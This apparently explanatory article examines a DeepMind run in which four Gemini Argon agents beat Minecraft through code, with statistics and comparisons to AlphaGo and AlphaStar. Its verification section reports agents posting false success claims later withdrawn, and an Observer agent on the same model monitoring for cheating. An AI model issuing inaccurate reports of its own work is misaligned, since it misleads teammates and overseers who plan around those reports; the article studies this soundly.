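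Bringing home the powder made from blaze rods was much harder. Players drop their items when they die, and in the Nether there is often lava or fire nearby that can destroy them. On one trip janesick burned to death carrying twelve blaze powder, enough for all the eyes the team needed. Another time a fireball from a Ghast, a flying monster, destroyed a pile of dropped items. Afterward auratian posted a rule for the whole team, and two minutes later janesick posted the cause and a fix. The agents also built a shelter called the South Pillbox beside the blazes and a bridge across a lake of lava. When a Ghast blew a hole in the bridge, they patched it. The team made its first Eyes of Ender more than six hours after getting its first blaze rods.

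### Two throws to find the stronghold

A thrown Eye of Ender flies a short way toward the nearest stronghold, showing its direction but not its distance. Throws from two different places give two lines, and the stronghold should be near where they cross.

Soon after the team had its first eyes, janesick wrote a program that threw one and recorded its position every 50 milliseconds, once for each step of the game's clock, for up to four and a half seconds. It had already thrown another eye from a different place a few minutes earlier. Minecraft describes a horizontal position with two coordinates, x and z, measured in blocks of one meter. The line from the first throw was

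(x, z) = (17.5, −164.526) + t₁ · (0.323733, −0.946149)

where the first pair is the starting point, the second pair is the direction, and t₁ is the distance along the line. The second throw gave a line of the same form, starting at (x₂, z₂) with direction (u₂, w₂) and distance t₂. Where the lines cross, both must give the same point:

17.5 + 0.323733 · t₁ = x₂ + u₂ · t₂

−164.526 − 0.946149 · t₁ = z₂ + w₂ · t₂

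These are two equations with two unknowns, t₁ and t₂. The program checked that the lines weren't almost parallel, because such lines would have no usable crossing, and then solved for t₁, which was about 1,280 meters. Putting this into the first line gives x = 17.5 + 0.323733 × 1,280, or about 432, and z = −164.526 − 0.946149 × 1,280, or about −1,376.

The room with the portal was actually at (463, −1406), 30 blocks below height zero. The estimate was therefore off by 31 blocks in one direction and 30 in the other, and

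√(31² + 30²) ≈ 43

so the horizontal error was 43 meters. That is very accurate over such a distance, since an error of one degree in a throw's direction would shift the line sideways by about 22 meters after 1,280. Part of the 43 meters may not even be an error of measurement, because an eye leads to the stronghold, which has many rooms, and not necessarily to the room with the portal.

The calculation uses only school geometry, but it shows an advantage of playing through code. The program read the eye's coordinates to four decimal places, while a person would have to judge its direction from the screen.

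The team then had to carry twelve eyes 1.3 kilometers from the village, and nearly lost them. auratian drowned while carrying all twelve, 8 meters from bulicame. Dropped items disappear after a few minutes, so janesick and auratian each sent bulicame the exact spot and the time the eyes would disappear. bulicame picked up all twelve with two and a half minutes left. The team lit the portal at 13 hours and 17 minutes, and the first agent entered the End 16 minutes later.

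### Nearly fourteen hours against the dragon

Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* pointed out that the last fight, against the dragon, took about half the run. Players arrive in the End on a small platform away from the main island. The dragon flies around the island and occasionally settles on a perch at its center. Ten tall obsidian pillars surround the perch, each topped with a crystal that heals the dragon. A team that ignores the crystals can hit the dragon repeatedly without getting closer to killing it.

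This is roughly what happened for the first seven hours. The agents had to build a bridge from the platform to the island and a staircase up its cliff. The dragon killed them 69 times during the fight, on average once every 12 minutes. Between attempts they studied its behavior phases and wrote rules in their shared notes: don't wait on the arrival platform, approach only while the dragon is perched, and leave the End if the dragon gets stuck.

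The exit from the End opens only when the dragon is dead, so the agents left by deliberately jumping into the void, as human players sometimes do, and came back to life at their beds in the ordinary world. When no player is left in the End, the server unloads it and the dragon resets. Seventeen and a half hours into the run, all four agents jumped within six minutes of one another to trigger this reset. It was a clever use of the rules, but it didn't address why the dragon kept recovering.

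About 21 hours in, auratian posted in the chat that the crystals were restoring the dragon to full health. It then worked out that an agent without a pickaxe could pile up dirt to climb beside a pillar, punch the crystal, and dig back down by hand. Dirt is available almost everywhere, so the method suited a team that kept dying and losing its equipment. Over the next 4 hours and 40 minutes, the agents destroyed all ten crystals, with gyldenia destroying six. The agent bulicame killed the dragon 39 minutes after the last crystal was destroyed, with 2.5 of its own 20 health points left.

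The team spent over a quarter of its time in the End before it acted on the crystals, even though they are central to the fight and familiar to anyone who has read a guide to it. Faldor and colleagues say that Argon knows a great deal about Minecraft, but they don't explain the delay. Perhaps the agents knew about the crystals all along but thought they couldn't reach them without tools, or perhaps surviving on the platform took up most of their attention.

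### Shared notes and shared code

The agents exchanged 229 messages before the win, about one for every 12 programs. The table shows how much each agent wrote and what it mainly did.

| Agent | Programs | Messages | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| janesick | 646 | 50 | Made tools, found the fortress, located the stronghold |
| gyldenia | 727 | 79 | Gathered food and supplies, destroyed six crystals |
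| auratian | 735 | 53 | Lit the Nether portal, found a way to reach the crystals |
| bulicame | 675 | 47 | Helped build the Enderman shelters, killed the dragon |

All four were copies of the same model with the same instructions, so their differences came from the chat and from what happened to each in the game. They posted the locations of chests, portals and dangers, warned one another, and collected the belongings of teammates who had died.

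Their notes were probably even more useful than the chat. Nineteen minutes into the run, gyldenia warned the others about a quirk in how Mineflayer crafts items and explained how to avoid it. A helper function with the fix appears in 655 of the team's programs, nearly a quarter of the total, and all four agents used it.

The agents kept 146 pieces of data and code in their bots' memory between programs. Of these, 42 were helper functions for jobs such as counting items, walking for a set time, and keeping a player afloat in water. In Voyager, the researchers had designed a skill library and a procedure for adding to it, whereas the Argon agents had only a general instruction to build reusable tools and chose what to build and where to keep it.

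The most widely used tool was a counter the agents created to keep old programs from interfering with new ones, a problem unrelated to Minecraft itself. When a program ran out of time, the client stopped waiting for it, but some of its code could keep running in the bot. An old program might still be moving the player toward a cave while a new one was trying to make the same player mine a tree. Each new program raised the counter by one, say from 41 to 42, so any code left over from program 41 could detect the change and stop itself. The agents referred to this counter in 1,519 programs, more than half of those they wrote.

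Faldor and colleagues call such practices "emergent behaviors" and compare them with the habits of effective human teams. The examples are convincing, but there was no comparison run with one agent, or with four agents that could not talk to each other, so nobody can say how much the teamwork helped. Copies of one player can also get in each other's way, and the Claude agent that killed the dragon in September had no team.

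### Errors, deaths and cost

The team wrote 2,783 programs, about 102 an hour, and roughly 610 of them (22 percent) ended in an error. An error usually delayed the agent by only a minute or two, and the agent could often tell from the error message what to change. A program could also finish without an error and still fail to do what the agent wanted, so 22 percent is not the failure rate of the agents' attempts.

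The players died 605 times, mostly because of monsters. Four players over 27 hours and 14 minutes make about 109 player-hours, so each player died about once every 11 minutes. At least four of these deaths were deliberate jumps into the void, but most were unintended and show how poorly the agents handled danger that developed faster than they could write programs. In NetHack, the first death would have ended the run, but a Minecraft player who dies only loses equipment and time, and a team that can store its goods in chests and recover dropped items can keep going after hundreds of deaths.

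The server also restarted six times, which paused the world for about 20 minutes in total. It saved the world every five minutes and resumed from the latest save, so a restart could undo a few minutes of work.

Faldor and colleagues estimate the cost from the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. Up to the win, the four players made roughly 24,000 calls to the model, reading about 1.35 billion tokens and writing about 16 million, including 4 million for thinking. The average call read about 56,000 tokens and wrote fewer than 700, because the model has to read its instructions, recent history and notes again each time. Most of the reading was repetition, and 91 percent of the tokens read came from a cache, a store of text that the model had already processed.

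At Argon's introductory list price this comes to about $520, or a little under $5 per player per hour. At the standard price it would be $1,040. The whole session, including a fifth agent that watched the game and a day of further activity after the dragon's death, cost about $810, or $1,620 at the standard price. These figures are what a customer would pay, not what it cost Google to train or run the model.

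### How DeepMind checked the result

The best evidence for the win is the server's log, which doesn't depend on what any agent reported. It shows that bulicame earned "Free the End", Minecraft's advancement (achievement) for killing the dragon, 27 hours and 14 minutes after the first program. The researchers also kept every program, its output and every chat message, and found that none of the programs had used a server command.

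The agents' own reports needed this kind of checking. One of auratian's programs announced in the chat a success that had not happened. Two minutes later auratian withdrew the claim, explaining that "my previous chat was an unguarded script branch", meaning that the program had posted the message without first checking that the success had occurred. One second after burning to death, janesick reported that it was coming back with twelve blaze powder. Within three minutes gyldenia pointed out the contradiction.

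Neither incident looks like an attempt to deceive. An agent that acts through programs often has to write its announcements before it knows the outcome, so it can easily report something false. A false report can still mislead a team that plans around it. Both corrections took only a few minutes, but Faldor and colleagues don't say how many false reports went uncorrected.

A fifth copy of the coding agent, the Observer, followed the session without playing. Its job was to compare the players' claims with the record and report any invented results or cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the evaluation. It could step in only if the environment broke down, for example if a tool stopped working, and could not help with strategy. It published a live report and flagged no cheating. Faldor and colleagues call it an independent witness. It was independent of the team, but it ran on the same model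 as the players and might have overlooked the same things. The researchers also reviewed a sample of the logs by hand and found no cheating.

The paper is less clear about whether the agents looked anything up during the run. None of the 2,839 programs they ran in the session, including 56 after the win, made a network request or referred to a web source, and neither the chat nor the Observer's report mentions one. But the agents could also search the web with a separate tool, without running a game program. At most about one model call in nine launched a game program, and Faldor and colleagues don't directly report whether any of the rest were web searches. If an agent had found a useful guide, it would probably have told the others, so the lack of any mention in the chat is some evidence that searching played little part. A count of the calls to the search tool would show whether the agents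 used it.

### The limits that the researchers state

Faldor and colleagues acknowledge most of the run's weaknesses. They say that Mineflayer gave the agents information that people have to work out from the screen or can't get at all, and that playing with a keyboard and mouse, as SIMA 2 does, "remains much harder". They also list the Easy setting, the many deaths and errors, the server restarts, and Argon's extensive prior knowledge of Minecraft and Mineflayer.

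Some of these limits make each other worse. Even on Easy, each player died about every 11 minutes, and the team needed more than six hours to get the blaze powder home. Normal difficulty would presumably have meant more deaths and lost equipment. The team might still have won, but later, because the game doesn't limit the number of attempts.

They also describe only one run. It was the first they launched, so they did not pick one success out of many attempts. But a single win is weak evidence of how often the same setup would succeed. Even a setup that works only one time in five could have won on its first attempt. It is just as unclear whether 27 hours and 14 minutes is a typical time. Another world might have had no lava in a village near the start, and another team might have thought of the dirt pillars ten hours earlier or not at all.

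## What each result shows about playing strength

AlphaGo and AlphaStar defeated human opponents who were trying to win. The Argon agents had no such opponent, so their win is hard to rank against those of the other two systems. The table compares the best-known test of each system.

| | AlphaGo, 2016 | AlphaStar, 2019 | Four Argon agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Lee Sedol | Players of similar rating on the European server | Minecraft's monsters and the Ender Dragon |
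| Success criterion | Winning the match | A rating at Grandmaster level | Killing the dragon once |
| Human yardstick | Lee Sedol himself | About 90,000 ranked players | No people tested under the same conditions |
| Interface | The exact board position | Game data, with a camera view and an action limit | Programs and text, through Mineflayer |
| Hidden information | None | Most of what the opponent is doing | Distant places, but not nearby buried blocks |
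| Trials | 5 games | 90 games in the final test, 30 per race | 1 run |
| Retries within a trial | None | None | Unlimited; the players died 605 times |
| Result | 4 wins | 25, 18 and 18 wins | 1 win |

### Opponents who adapt and a task that stays the same

After losing three games to AlphaGo, Lee Sedol found a way to win the fourth. AlphaStar's opponents had less chance to adapt, because most of them didn't know they were facing a program, but they could still scout its army and change their plans to counter it. The Ender Dragon doesn't adapt, so what the agents learned about its behavior phases and how to reach the crystals stayed valid for the rest of the fight.

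A win against a rated opponent also places the winner on a scale. Under the Elo system, a player who leads an opponent by d rating points should win a share of games equal to

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Under the Elo formula, a player's expected score is 0.5 against an opponent with the same rating and 0.64 against one rated 100 points lower. Solving the formula for the rating difference makes it possible to estimate ratings from results. This doesn't work for the Argon team, because the Ender Dragon has no rating. Killing it is a fixed task, and a team that barely manages it gets the same result as one that could do it in an hour.

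Time and deaths can tell such teams apart, and on both the Argon team looks weak, even for the Easy setting.

The unlimited retries helped a great deal. Suppose a journey has ten dangerous steps and a player survives each one 80 percent of the time. With a single life, the chance of finishing is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. With three tries at each step, it is (1 − 0.2³)^10, or about 92 percent, although the player is no better at any of the steps. In practice, the team also lost equipment and time with each retry.

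The table is unfair to the Argon agents in one respect. AlphaGo and AlphaStar practiced before their tests, and their losses in practice don't count against them. The Argon agents did all their practicing during the run that DeepMind reported, so some of the 605 deaths are equivalent to lost training games. A second run that started with the agents' notes and helper functions would be a fairer measure of how well they played by the end, but DeepMind has not reported one.

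### How long people take to beat Minecraft

Faldor and colleagues compare the team's time of 27 hours and 14 minutes with two human times. The median for Minecraft's main story is 45 hours on HowLongToBeat, a website where players report how long games took them. The speedrun record for a random world is under seven minutes. Taken at face value, these times would make the team faster than a typical player but far slower than an expert.

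The comparison with the human median of 45 hours depends on how the team's time is counted. The team finished in 27 hours by the clock, which is less than the median, but its four players used 109 player-hours in total, more than twice the median. Counting only the time when a program was running, about 40 percent of the total, gives 44 player-hours, nearly the same as the median.

The site's median also reflects a different kind of play. Many people learn Minecraft as they play and stop to build a house or explore a cave, while the agents already knew the game and had a single goal. The median isn't limited to the Easy setting or to teams of four, either.

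The speedrun record is an even worse comparison. The agents took more than 230 times as long, but the record is the best of a huge number of attempts by experts, who usually give up on a world as soon as it looks slow, while DeepMind reported its first run. A fair comparison would need either an expert's ordinary time in a random world or the fastest of many agent runs.

A third example at least involves a team. In *Kai Cenat and IShowSpeed beat hardcore Minecraft*, Enriquez reports that two streamers killed the dragon 105 hours and 43 minutes into a challenge on Hardcore, a setting where players can't come back after dying. The challenge ran from August 17 to 22, so this total must include time when they weren't playing. The length of the last fight is a more useful comparison. The streamers took about 10 minutes, while the Argon team spent nearly 14 hours in the End and needed 39 minutes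 even after destroying the last crystal. One fight by two people is weak evidence, but the gap is so large that the agents were almost certainly much worse at fighting the dragon than people who know how.

The best comparison with people comes from a different experiment. In *EviCraft*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a set of Minecraft tools and let researchers control what information the tools can use. In the line-of-sight condition, the tools can use information only about blocks and creatures that the player could have seen by looking in every direction, or has touched. In the other condition, they can use everything the server has sent to the player, including the location of ore behind solid rock, as Mineflayer does.

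People and a language model, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, tried to find a diamond within a time limit, using the same commands and the same line-of-sight information. The people succeeded in 22 of 30 attempts and the model in 11 of 30. When the model's tools could also look up buried ore, it succeeded in all 30. The model was the same in both conditions, so it overtook the people because its tools could find the diamond.

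This was one stage of the game in one world, and the model was not Argon. Still, it is a good reason to distrust any comparison between the Argon run and human play that ignores the interface, because a program that can look up where diamonds are has a different task from a person who has to search for them.

### What one, five and a hundred trials can show

The tests also differ in size. Suppose a system wins each trial with probability p. The chance of exactly k wins in n trials is

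C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials are the wins. An exact 95 percent interval, also called a Clopper–Pearson interval, gives the range of p that is reasonably compatible with a result. At its lower end, a result at least as good as the real one would happen only 2.5 percent of the time. At its upper end, a result no better than the real one would happen only 2.5 percent of the time.

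For one win in one run, the 95 percent confidence interval for the win rate runs from 2.5 to 100 percent. The lower end is 2.5 percent because a system with that win rate would have a 2.5 percent chance of winning a single run. The upper end is 100 percent because a system that always wins would also have this record.

AlphaGo's 4 wins in 5 games against Lee Sedol take a little more work. Doing at least as well means winning four games or five, so the lower end solves

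5p⁴ · (1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.025

which gives p ≈ 0.284. Doing no better means anything except five wins, so the upper end solves

1 − p⁵ = 0.025

which gives p ≈ 0.995. For AlphaGo Zero's 100 wins in 100 games, the lower end solves p^100 = 0.025, or p ≈ 0.964.

| Test | Wins | 95% interval for the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo against Fan Hui, formal match | 5 of 5 | 47.8% to 100% |
| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol | 4 of 5 | 28.4% to 99.5% |
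| AlphaGo Zero against the version that beat Lee | 100 of 100 | 96.4% to 100% |
| AlphaStar as Protoss, final test | 25 of 30 | 65.3% to 94.4% |
| AlphaStar as Terran, and again as Zerg | 18 of 30 | 40.6% to 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra in NetHack | 1 of 3 | 0.8% to 90.6% |
| Argon agents in Minecraft | 1 of 1 | 2.5% to 100% |

AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol was weaker evidence than the match's fame suggests. If the two had been equally strong, AlphaGo would still have had a 19 percent chance of winning at least four of the five games. The 95 percent confidence interval for AlphaGo's strength runs from about 160 Elo points below Lee to about 900 above. The evidence that Go programs had overtaken people became overwhelming only with later results, such as AlphaGo Master's 60–0 record against top professionals.

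The Minecraft interval rules out very few success rates, since the result is compatible with a setup that works one time in 20 and with one that never fails. But a single win can show that something is possible, and before the autumn of 2026 no AI agent was known to have beaten Minecraft. For AlphaGo, the question from the start was whether it could beat the best human players, and how reliably.

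These intervals assume that the chance of winning is the same in every trial and that the trials don't influence each other. Lee's games probably violate these assumptions, since he could learn from each game while AlphaGo stayed the same. The four players in the single Minecraft run can't be counted as four trials, because they shared a world, their notes and the final result.

The calculation also assumes a number of trials fixed in advance. Astra's NetHack win came on its third attempt. If the plan was to stop at the first win, the upper end of its interval falls from 90.6 to 84.2 percent. The two methods agree for a win on the first attempt, so the Minecraft figure doesn't depend on whether DeepMind would have tried again after a failure. But if DeepMind would not have published a failed first run, the published win is weaker evidence about the setup than the interval implies.

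Even a narrow interval applies only to the conditions of the test. AlphaGo Zero's 96.4 percent is a lower bound on its win rate against one particular program that was playing normally, and the attacks on KataGo showed that a program with a superhuman record can do badly against an unusual opponent. AlphaStar's win rates, by contrast, understate its strength, because playing opponents of similar strength pulls any player's win rate towards 50 percent. Its rating is the better measure.

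For Minecraft, the time a team takes to win may be a better thing to estimate than its win rate, because a persistent team with no limit on time or deaths might succeed nearly always. A second run with the same setup and a new random world would be equally likely to take more or less time than the first.

More runs would be cheap by the standards of AI research. At the players' cost of about $520 per run, five more would come to about $2,600 and 35 more to about $18,200. Six wins in six runs would raise the lower end of the interval to 54 percent, and 36 wins in 36 runs would raise it to just over 90 percent.

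### The reception in October

Much of the press coverage noted the same weaknesses. Tom's Hardware put the Easy setting, the 605 deaths and the cost in its headline. Hawking (2026), in *Four AI Agents Have Slain Minecraft's Ender Dragon*, pointed out that the agents failed at many things people consider straightforward. Hawking still found the teamwork interesting, and argued that the run was more about taking on a large, complicated coding task than about slaying a dragon. That reading fits the evidence well, since the agents spent the run writing and repairing programs.

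Leong (2026), in *Google's Gemini AI Agents Beat Minecraft After 27 Hours*, was more enthusiastic but attributed part of the success to "multimodal reasoning", which usually means reasoning about images as well as text. The agents played from text alone, which is easier than playing from the screen, so the term overstates what they did.

The researcher Joseph Suarez considered the Minecraft win far less impressive than winning NetHack. He seems to be right about skill under pressure, since GPT-6 Astra had to win NetHack on a single life. But Minecraft was harder in one respect, because it kept running while the Argon agents were thinking, whereas NetHack is turn-based. Both had inside information, Astra from the game's source code and the Argon agents from Mineflayer.

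Killing the Ender Dragon was considered a hard goal for AI before Gemini 4 Argon did it. Scientific American reported that when Dreamer learned to find diamonds, Jeff Clune, one of the researchers behind VPT, had already named killing the dragon as an even bigger target.

Faldor and colleagues describe the run as a test of whether agents can turn what they know into working programs and coordinate as a team over a day-long task. The best reply to the critics is that it was never a test of expert play. The deaths count partly in the agents' favor because they show how often the team had to recover. An agent that lost track of its goal after the hundredth death, or kept repeating the same plan, would not have finished.

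This reply is more convincing about persistence and recovery than about coordination, because there was no single-agent run for comparison. The DeepMind paper's figure of "thousands of dependent steps" also seems high. The team ran thousands of programs, but many of them failed or repaired earlier failures, and the chain the agents had to complete in order has thirteen main steps.

### Later tests with other models

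As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repetition of the DeepMind run, with Argon or another model, or on a harder setting. The closest comparable success is the Claude agent's dragon kill on Normal, which came earlier and relied on ready-made tools. Two recent papers tested other models on much of the same chain of steps, and both suggest that success depended a lot on the interface and the retries.

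In their main experiment, Yi and colleagues gave six models an hour of game time on Easy difficulty to get as far as they could towards opening the End portal. Players respawned after dying, and the clock stopped while a model was thinking. Each model played each of ten worlds five times in each condition.

Three mid-sized models found a diamond in 32 to 40 percent of runs with line-of-sight information, and in 76 to 94 percent when their tools could read buried blocks. Without access to buried blocks, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest of the six models, found a diamond in 72 percent of runs, but it obtained obsidian in only 12 percent and never reached the Nether. With access, it reached the Nether in 52 percent.

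To check whether anything other than seeing through rock explained the difference, the researchers removed only the line-of-sight requirement and left the tools' range and memory unchanged. Two of the models then closed 93 and 96 percent of the gap. Doubling the time from one hour to two helped much less. It raised one model's diamond rate from 32 to 46 percent, and that model still never entered the Nether.

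The Argon team had far more than two hours and might eventually have found its diamonds and the fortress by ordinary searching. These results suggest that ordinary searching would have taken much longer.

Access to hidden information helped little in fighting. In one stage, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash started with weapons inside a Nether fortress. It completed the stage in 2 of 30 attempts with line-of-sight information and in 7 of 30 with full access, and died in all the others. If Argon is about as vulnerable there, its unlimited lives helped it at least as much as seeing through rock did.

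*EviCraft* covers the game only up to the portal. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* tests models on the full task, including the dragon, using first-person images of the game. Death also set agents back much further than in DeepMind's run. An agent could keep its notes, but death wiped its inventory and undid every change to the world, including its portal.

GPT-6 Astra, with a memory system that stored past images and let it search them, reached 16 of the 24 milestones in each of three worlds. Claude Opus 5 averaged 10.3 with the same system. Without any lasting memory, Astra averaged 6.3, nearly ten fewer than with the system. None of the models killed the dragon within the limit of 36,000 game steps. The test changed the view, the penalty for dying, the time allowed and the number of players all at once, so the results don't show which of these kept Astra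 from getting further.

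## Where the Gemini agents' knowledge came from

Besides unlimited lives and the information Mineflayer gave them, the Argon agents had the advantage of already knowing about Minecraft, whereas AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go. Faldor and colleagues attribute the agents' knowledge of Minecraft to Argon's training data, so the phrase "without game-specific training" is less clear than it sounds.

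### How a model learns a game by reading

Language models learn from text much as AlphaGo's first policy network learned from recorded games. The network reads a passage and gives a probability to each word that might come next. If p is the probability it gave to the word that actually follows, training adjusts the parameters to reduce

−log p

Suppose the passage is "you need a diamond pickaxe to mine" and the next word is "obsidian". If the network gives this word a probability of 0.05, the loss is 3.00, and at 0.5 it is 0.69. To predict well across many such passages, the network has to learn which tools mine which blocks. Programs are text too, so it can learn Mineflayer's commands in the same way.

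AlphaGo's network imitated players' moves, while a language model imitates human writing, which includes explanations. One sentence in a guide is enough for a reader to learn that the crystals should be destroyed before attacking the dragon. A program learning by trial and error might need thousands of lost fights to discover this. But the team's 605 deaths suggest that reading about a fight isn't the same as practicing one.

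A Minecraft guide in Argon's training data would have changed its parameters, just as a recorded game changed AlphaGo's. But training is game-specific only if it is meant to teach the model to play the game, and presumably nobody included the guide for that reason. The phrase "without game-specific training" therefore probably fits Argon, but it describes the developers' intent, and a model trained this way can still have a great deal of information about the game in its parameters.

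### What Google has disclosed about Argon's training

It is harder to establish whether Argon also practiced in games. According to *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* (Moon, 2026), Google trained the model to be good at knowledge work, cybersecurity defense and creative writing, but the training data for these intended uses could still include games. Faldor and colleagues neither mention nor rule out that Argon was trained in games or simulated environments.

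Such a disclosure would normally appear in Argon's model card, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists as updated on October 13, or in the short section on model training in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In the past, Google has described its training data too broadly to answer a question like this. The *Google Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research center that studies how much AI companies disclose, reproduces Google's description of an earlier model's training data. The description lists web documents, code, images, audio and video, followed by examples of instructions, human preferences and tool use. Google then adds that "we do not publicly disclose further details for security reasons".

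The list is too general to show where the agents' knowledge came from. The web documents could include Minecraft's wiki, the code could include Mineflayer programs, and the video could include hours of recorded play. The examples of tool use may or may not come from simulated environments.

DeepMind has trained other Gemini models on games. InfoQ (2025) reports that SIMA 2, which plays from the screen, uses a small Gemini model trained on a mixture of gameplay and the kind of data Gemini was originally trained on. The researchers called the mixture "crucial" for keeping the model's earlier abilities, such as understanding images. Moufarek and Bolton describe a growing collection of games that DeepMind uses for research with the studios' agreement. It includes Valheim, Satisfactory and Space Engineers, in which players gather materials and build things, but their list of partner games does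 not include Minecraft. They don't connect any of this to Argon.

There is no evidence that Argon practiced in any game during training, though it may have. Even if it did, practice with a keyboard and mouse would have been of limited use for writing JavaScript. Training in software work probably helped the agents more, since they spent 27 hours writing programs, reading error messages and fixing problems.

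### Learning in parameters and learning in notes

AlphaGo and AlphaStar improved by changing their parameters. In its simplest form, each update is

θ_new = θ_old − α · g

where θ is a parameter, g measures how quickly the loss rises as that parameter increases, and α is a small number that limits the size of the step. If θ is 0.500, g is 2 and α is 0.001, the new value is 0.498. A single game has almost no effect on how the network plays. After millions of games, the changes affect every move it makes, although nobody can look through the numbers and find the rule it has learned about, say, ladders.

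Learning in notes works differently. Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Plasticity*, describe it with the formula

I_new = U_M(I_old, E)

Here I is an agent's inventory of notes, strategies and programs, and E is the evidence from its latest games. U is the process of revising the inventory, and the subscript M means that the model itself does the revising. Revision does not change M, so everything the agent has learned is in I.

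Argon's parameters appear to have stayed fixed during the Minecraft run. Faldor and colleagues never state this directly, but they describe no training during the run and calculate its cost as that of ordinary calls to the model. The agents saved what they learned in shared notes and helper functions.

An agent can write a useful note after a single failure. When gyldenia came across the crafting quirk, the whole team soon had the fix, and no one had to see the same error thousands of times. People can also read the notes, and another model could use them. But while a network uses its parameters in every decision, a note helps only if the agent finds it and applies it at the right moment, so an agent that has written "never wait on the arrival platform" can still wait there.

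The crafting fix in the notes would work in any Minecraft world, but the coordinates of a chest are useful only in the world where they were recorded. A fresh copy of Argon without the notes would start again with only what it learned in training.

### Chollet's distinction between skill and learning

François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the ARC series of tests, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is a poor measure of a system's intelligence, because developers can achieve almost any level of skill by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, accounting for its prior knowledge, its experience and how unfamiliar the tasks are. By this measure, if two systems reach the same level at an unfamiliar game, the one that needed less knowledge and practice is more intelligent.

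| System | Knowledge of the game at the start | Experience of the game | Skill reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, three-day run | The rules and the symmetry of the board | 4.9 million games against itself | Beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol 100–0 |
| AlphaStar | None in its parameters, though its designers knew the game well | 971,000 human replays, then 44 days in the league | Grandmaster |
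| Argon team | Extensive, from text and code | 109 player-hours | One dragon kill on Easy |

AlphaGo Zero became extraordinarily skilled at Go after 4.9 million practice games, which would take a person playing one game a day more than 13,000 years. AlphaStar needed a large archive of human play and a very long period of practice. Neither was an efficient learner by Chollet's standard, although AlphaGo Zero started with very little knowledge.

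The Argon team's 109 hours are few compared with these figures, but that doesn't make it an efficient learner, because most of the relevant experience came from people who had played Minecraft and written about it, and the model learned from their writing during training. Nobody knows how many Minecraft pages were in Argon's training data or how much they contributed, so its prior knowledge can't be quantified. Its rate of learning during the run is also unknown, since DeepMind didn't test the agents on the same task before and after.

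People also start with prior knowledge. Someone who has never played Minecraft still expects lava to burn and a bridge to need supports at the edge of a cliff. Chollet's comparison is fairest between systems with similar prior knowledge, and AlphaGo Zero and Argon share almost none. Whether a system's ability comes from knowledge or from fast learning may not matter to someone who just wants a task done, but it matters when nobody has written about the task.

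### When the training cost is paid

A specialist has to be trained again for each new game, whereas developers pay for a general model's training once and then use it for many tasks. Let S be the cost of training a specialist for one game, G the cost of training the general model, and r the extra cost of having the general model play a game instead of a trained specialist. For n different games, each played once, the general model is cheaper overall when

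n > G / (S − r)

provided that S is larger than r. With invented costs of G = 1,000, S = 10 and r = 1, the general model becomes cheaper from the 112th game onward. In practice, games don't have to cover G at all. Companies train models such as Argon to sell them for coding and office work, so a researcher who wants to try one in Minecraft pays only for running it.

The published chip counts and training times come to about 1,100 GPU-days for AlphaGo's imitation and self-play stages, not counting the value network, and about 16,900 TPU-days for AlphaStar's league. The chips differ too much to compare the two numbers directly. No such figure for Argon appears to be public, but its training almost certainly took far more computing than AlphaGo's or AlphaStar's. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists TPUs as the hardware for an earlier Gemini model.

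Specialists are cheaper to run. Another match with a trained AlphaStar network costs very little, while a new Minecraft team without the notes would presumably cost about $520 again. It therefore makes sense to train a specialist to play a million games of StarCraft, but to use a general model to try a hundred different games once each.

### Practice with fixed parameters

Testing a model repeatedly while it practices can show how much it learns beyond what it already knew. Singh and colleagues did this with chess, Go on a 5 by 5 board, Hex on a 6 by 6 board, and NetHack. The models' parameters stayed fixed and each game began with a fresh context, so an agent could carry over only the Python tools, strategies and notes in its inventory.

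In the harder of two chess conditions, each round began with 16 training games against Stockfish, which the researchers limited to 20,000 positions per move. The agent then received records of these games and feedback on the quality of its moves, and revised its inventory. A revision had to pass automatic checks before the agent could use it. In each round, the agent also played 12 test games at the training level and 12 against stronger opponents, so the researchers could see whether the inventory helped in new games. The agent never saw the records or scores of these games. It had no network access, so it couldn't look up a chess program.

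A score is the percentage of possible points, with a draw counting as half a win. For example, seven wins, two draws and three losses give a score of about 67 percent. The board games had 20 rounds of revision and NetHack had 40, with ten new games in each round. The table shows some of the results at the training level. The later chess scores are averages over the last five tests, and the NetHack figures are averages over the first three and the last five.

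| Game | Model | Score at the start | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, harder condition | Claude Fable 5 | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Chess, harder condition | Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 66.4% |
| Chess, harder condition | GPT-5.6 Sol | Near 0% | 36.9% |
| 5×5 Go | Claude Fable 5 | 20% | 80% |
| 6×6 Hex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40% | 77.5% |
| NetHack | Claude Opus 5.5 | About 2,000 points | About 6,000 points |
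| NetHack | Claude Opus 4.8 | About 700 points | About 730 points |
| NetHack | GPT-5.6 Sol | About 570 points | About 420 points |
| NetHack | GPT-5.6 Luna | About 210 points | About 120 points |

Claude Fable 5 also went from 0 to 50 percent against the stronger Go opponents, so its notes and tools were useful beyond the level it had practiced at. This is clear evidence that a model can get better at a game without changing its parameters. But the 5 by 5 board in this test has only 25 points, while the board AlphaGo mastered has 361, and 80 percent against these opponents can't be compared with AlphaGo's results.

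Many models gained little or nothing. Several stayed near their first scores in chess, and a few got worse. Claude Opus 4.8 improved at Hex but got worse at Go. Claude Opus 5 improved a lot at Go until the last round, when an error in a tool it had made sharply lowered its score. Such errors are a particular danger of this kind of learning because they affect every later game that relies on the tool.

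Singh and colleagues use the word "plasticity" for the gain in an agent's test score divided by the cost of its learning:

P = (S_end − S_start) / C

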